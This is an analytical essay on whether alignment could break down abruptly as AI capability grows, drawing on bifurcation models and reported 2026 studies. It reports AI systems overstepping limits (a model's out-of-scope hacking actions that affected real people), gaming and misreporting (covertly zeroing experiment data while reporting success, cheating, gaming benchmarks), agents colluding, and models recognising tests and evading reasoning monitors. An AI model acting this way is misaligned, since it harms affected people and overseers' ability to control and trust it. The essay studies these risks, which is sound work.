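### Two outcomes from the same recipe

When a jump is possible, training runs that differ only in their random seed can end in different places. In the jump equation, for example, if the runs' starting errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 1 percent of runs start outside the aligned basin and end up far away when m = −0.2. This rises to about 9 percent at m = −0.1 and about 62 percent at m = −0.01. Hardly any runs end in between. In the smooth case, all the runs end up close together while m is below zero.

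The average over all runs hides this. At m = −0.1 the average final error is only about 0.09, which could be mistaken for a slight drift in every run. The developer has to look at each run separately and needs many of them, because with a 9 percent chance of failure, 20 runs would all come out aligned about one time in seven. Training a small model that many times is cheap, but it is far too expensive for a frontier model, which its developer may train only once.

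Two clusters could also reflect a difference in capability rather than in goals. Researchers who repeated training from different seeds found that on some tasks, near the size at which models begin to succeed, some runs acquire the skill and others don't. The two clusters often remain when performance is measured on a continuous scale. If cheating requires such a skill, the runs could split into cheaters and non-cheaters even though they all have the same goal. A developer could check by teaching the skill to the runs that lack it and seeing whether they start to cheat.

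### Unstable or merely overtaken

An old behavior can stop being the best one without becoming unstable. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which eight agents decide at the same time whether to collude. In one version, each colluder's capital grows by 20 percent if at least four agents collude and shrinks by 20 percent if fewer do. Agents who don't collude keep what they have.

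Everyone does better if all eight collude than if nobody does, so honesty is not the best outcome for the group. But it is stable, because an agent who colludes alone loses money. The population tips only if enough agents are already colluding. If the agents choose independently and maximize their expected reward, an agent gains by colluding when each of the others does so with a probability above the following value:

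| Colluders needed for success | Probability at which colluding starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 percent |
| 4 | 36 percent |
| 6 | 64 percent |
| 8 | 91 percent |

In the version that needed four colluders, agents running the small model Qwen3-8B colluded 76.8 percent of the time. Alignment training lowered this to 57.1 percent with DPO and 35.7 percent with GRPO. By this calculation, the DPO rate is well above the tipping point and the GRPO rate is almost exactly on it. Han and colleagues found that collusion rose over three rounds when success needed two or four colluders, and that early failures discouraged it when success needed six or eight. They varied the number of colluders needed but not the agents' capability. The payoffs can explain the tipping without a change in any agent's goal.

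Their other experiment looks less like a tipping point. They trained Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool. The GRPO-trained version initially used the tool on 57.3 percent of hard problems. That share fell to 41.4 percent after one easy problem, then to 32.5, 26.8, 22.3 and 17.2 percent after two, three, four and five. Han and colleagues describe the process as a phase transition and place the steepest drop between two and three easy problems, but in their figures it comes earlier for all three versions of the model. Tool use fell quickly and then more slowly, whereas a small, self-reinforcing deviation would grow slowly at first and then speed up.

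A developer can tell instability from overtaking by starting a capable model in the old behavior, disturbing it very slightly and continuing training. If even the smallest disturbance grows, the old behavior is unstable. If the model returns to the old behavior after a small disturbance but not after a large one, that behavior is still an attractor. Unstable behavior doesn't prove that the goal is unstable, so the developer also has to show weaker models the new option.

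In a similar test, Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without indicating who wrote it. The number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so part of the effect came from knowing how to cheat. Approval also mattered, since copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record added that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. An agent whose goal was always to have its work accepted could behave in all these ways.

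### Smooth curves under abrupt behavior

In 2022, two researchers argued that we may be able to see a sharp left turn coming. They looked at seven tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models, on which accuracy stayed low as models grew and then rose sharply. The log-likelihood of the correct answers (the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to them) had been rising smoothly all along. They proposed tracking the log-likelihood of dangerous behaviors, such as deception and power-seeking, the same way. They later clarified that this might show whether a behavior will eventually appear, but not when.

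One critic replied that the researchers had shown only the tasks on which accuracy jumped. If the curves for tasks that never improved look just as smooth, we can't use a smooth curve to predict on which tasks accuracy will jump. A defender suggested a fair test, in which forecasters who haven't seen the large models' scores try to predict them from the small models. The defender expected the forecasters to succeed.

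Another problem is that larger models get better at coherent behavior of every kind. Suppose the probability of a coherent deceptive answer rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, while the probability of any coherent answer rises from one in 1,000 to one in 10. The deceptive answer has become 100 times as likely, but its share of the coherent answers is still one in 1,000. Trends can also reverse. In one earlier study, the log-likelihoods of right and wrong answers rose together for a long time and then separated. Another critic doubted that the method could work across the most important kind of change, because someone who measured how likely a chimpanzee is to invent algebra would get a number close to zero and learn little about humans.

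Log-likelihood describes a model's current behavior but not how stable that behavior is, which is the main difficulty in using it to anticipate a bifurcation. In the jump equation, the aligned goal stays exactly at zero until it becomes unstable, so measuring the goal alone would give no warning. The proposal is more promising if the equation includes a small constant push. With a push of 0.01, the goal rests at 0.02 when m = −0.5, at 0.05 when m = −0.2 and at 0.12 when m = −0.1, shortly before it jumps to 0.96. These errors are small, but each is more than twice the last, which would be easy to see on a logarithmic scale.

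Measurements inside a network might reveal more. Small language models learn to continue repeated patterns during one brief stage of training, as a particular internal mechanism forms, and the overall loss curve hardly shows the change. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, researchers have found measures of the mechanism that solves the problems, and these improve while the network still does badly on new problems. But they designed those measures after working out how the finished network solves the problems. Nobody knows which mechanism to measure for the goal of a large model.

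### The trend across frontier models

These experiments mostly vary training, experience or social exposure. Capability varies most between successive frontier models, where the overall trend in alignment looks fairly good. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. But he thinks alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes, and he lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the unsolved problems. He also notes that models have so far done little scheming, which lets developers use them to monitor one another. If they began to scheme, he says, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

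Some results from 2026 don't fit a simple trend of improvement. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software, although it notes that the prompts can affect the rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge and internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

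Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory. Each model worked on an experiment that would remove a second model's ability to describe its own inner states, and the second model had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those, it hid what it had done, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting success. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to hide its interference, which it did in one run.

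Four of the models were successive versions of Claude Opus. In order of release, they interfered openly in 8, 13, 2 and 5 of 20 runs, with no steady trend. With so few runs, 5 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from 11 to 47 percent. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario by searching for failures in particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5.

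Each new model also differs from the last in its training data and safety training, so even a clear trend would not show the effect of capability alone. Ranking the models by capability is also becoming a problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Models may also behave better because they recognize tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of runs, testers see misbehavior in 8 percent of all runs. If a later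 model suspects a test in 80 percent of runs, they see misbehavior in only 2 percent, although the model would behave just as badly outside a test. But suspicion doesn't always come with better behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in four of the eight in which it didn't.

Developers can also improve a score without improving much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports on several kinds of alignment training tried on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but the improvement didn't appear in separate audits. The experiment varied the training data, not capability, but it shows why a trend on a familiar test can mislead. *Evidence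 about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

### Why a good trend is weak evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current models, based partly on experience with earlier ones. One limitation is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The company had also become slightly less confident overall, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

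Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and based only on the internal version of the report. If they are right, the main reason to think the models are safe will weaken as capabilities increase.

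Experience with weaker models provides some evidence, because it rules out a threshold at or below their level of capability. Suppose we assign a 50 percent chance to the aligned attractor never losing stability, and otherwise expect the threshold at one of the next ten generations of models, each equally likely. If four generations pass safely, the chance that there is a threshold at all falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. But the chance that the next generation crosses it rises from 5 to 6.25 percent, because four of the other possibilities are gone. Someone who was already sure that no threshold could come before the fifth generation would learn nothing from the first four.

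Measuring stability could be more informative than measuring scores. If each generation of agents returned to the intended goal faster than the last, that would be evidence against a nearby threshold. A slower return would be a reason to worry, even if every score improved.

### What could count against the hypothesis

Soares expects AI systems to improve on alignment measures before the sharp left turn, and he thinks this will give people a false sense of security. He draws an analogy to chimpanzees, which follow human cues more easily than squirrels do. He sees no reason to expect that an enhanced chimpanzee, once it understood genetic fitness, would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger.

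He responds to the charge that this makes his view unfalsifiable by naming the few things that could change his mind, such as seeing AI pass certain unspecified capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. Full superintelligence without one would convince him, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

Someone can fairly decide in advance to ignore certain evidence, but only if they ignore it whether it supports or undermines the hypothesis. If a worsening trend would raise their confidence from 50 to 60 percent, and they had thought worsening and improvement equally likely, then an improving trend has to lower it to 40. If improvement wouldn't lower their confidence, they can't treat a scandal about a misbehaving model as confirmation. And if no trend could count against the hypothesis, no trend can support it either, and the case for it has to rest entirely on the arguments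 about evolution and training.

Some people on the other side may be making a similar mistake when they ask why models that have never shown any sign of plotting to take over would suddenly start. Crossing a threshold could be one reason. Others use "sharp left turn" to mean the point at which AIs begin to learn on their own without limit, as human civilization has. They say this hasn't started yet, so good behavior until now is no evidence about it. On that definition, tests should vary how long and how freely an agent learns on its own, because larger models of the same kind might never reach the threshold.

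How capable a system has to be before it can turn also matters. *it matters when the first sharp left turn happens* considers studying such turns safely by putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failure. This helps only if turns can happen, or researchers can cause them, well below human-level capability. If the first one can happen only near that level, researchers would have to experiment on systems that may be hard to contain.

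A modeler can still make testable predictions. For example, someone who expects a threshold within two generations could predict that the next model will take at least twice as long as the current one to recover from a standard push, while a harmless habit recovers as fast as before. If the model recovers faster than that, this version of the hypothesis has failed. The modeler could move the threshold to a later generation, but would then have to explain why the prediction failed and make a new one.
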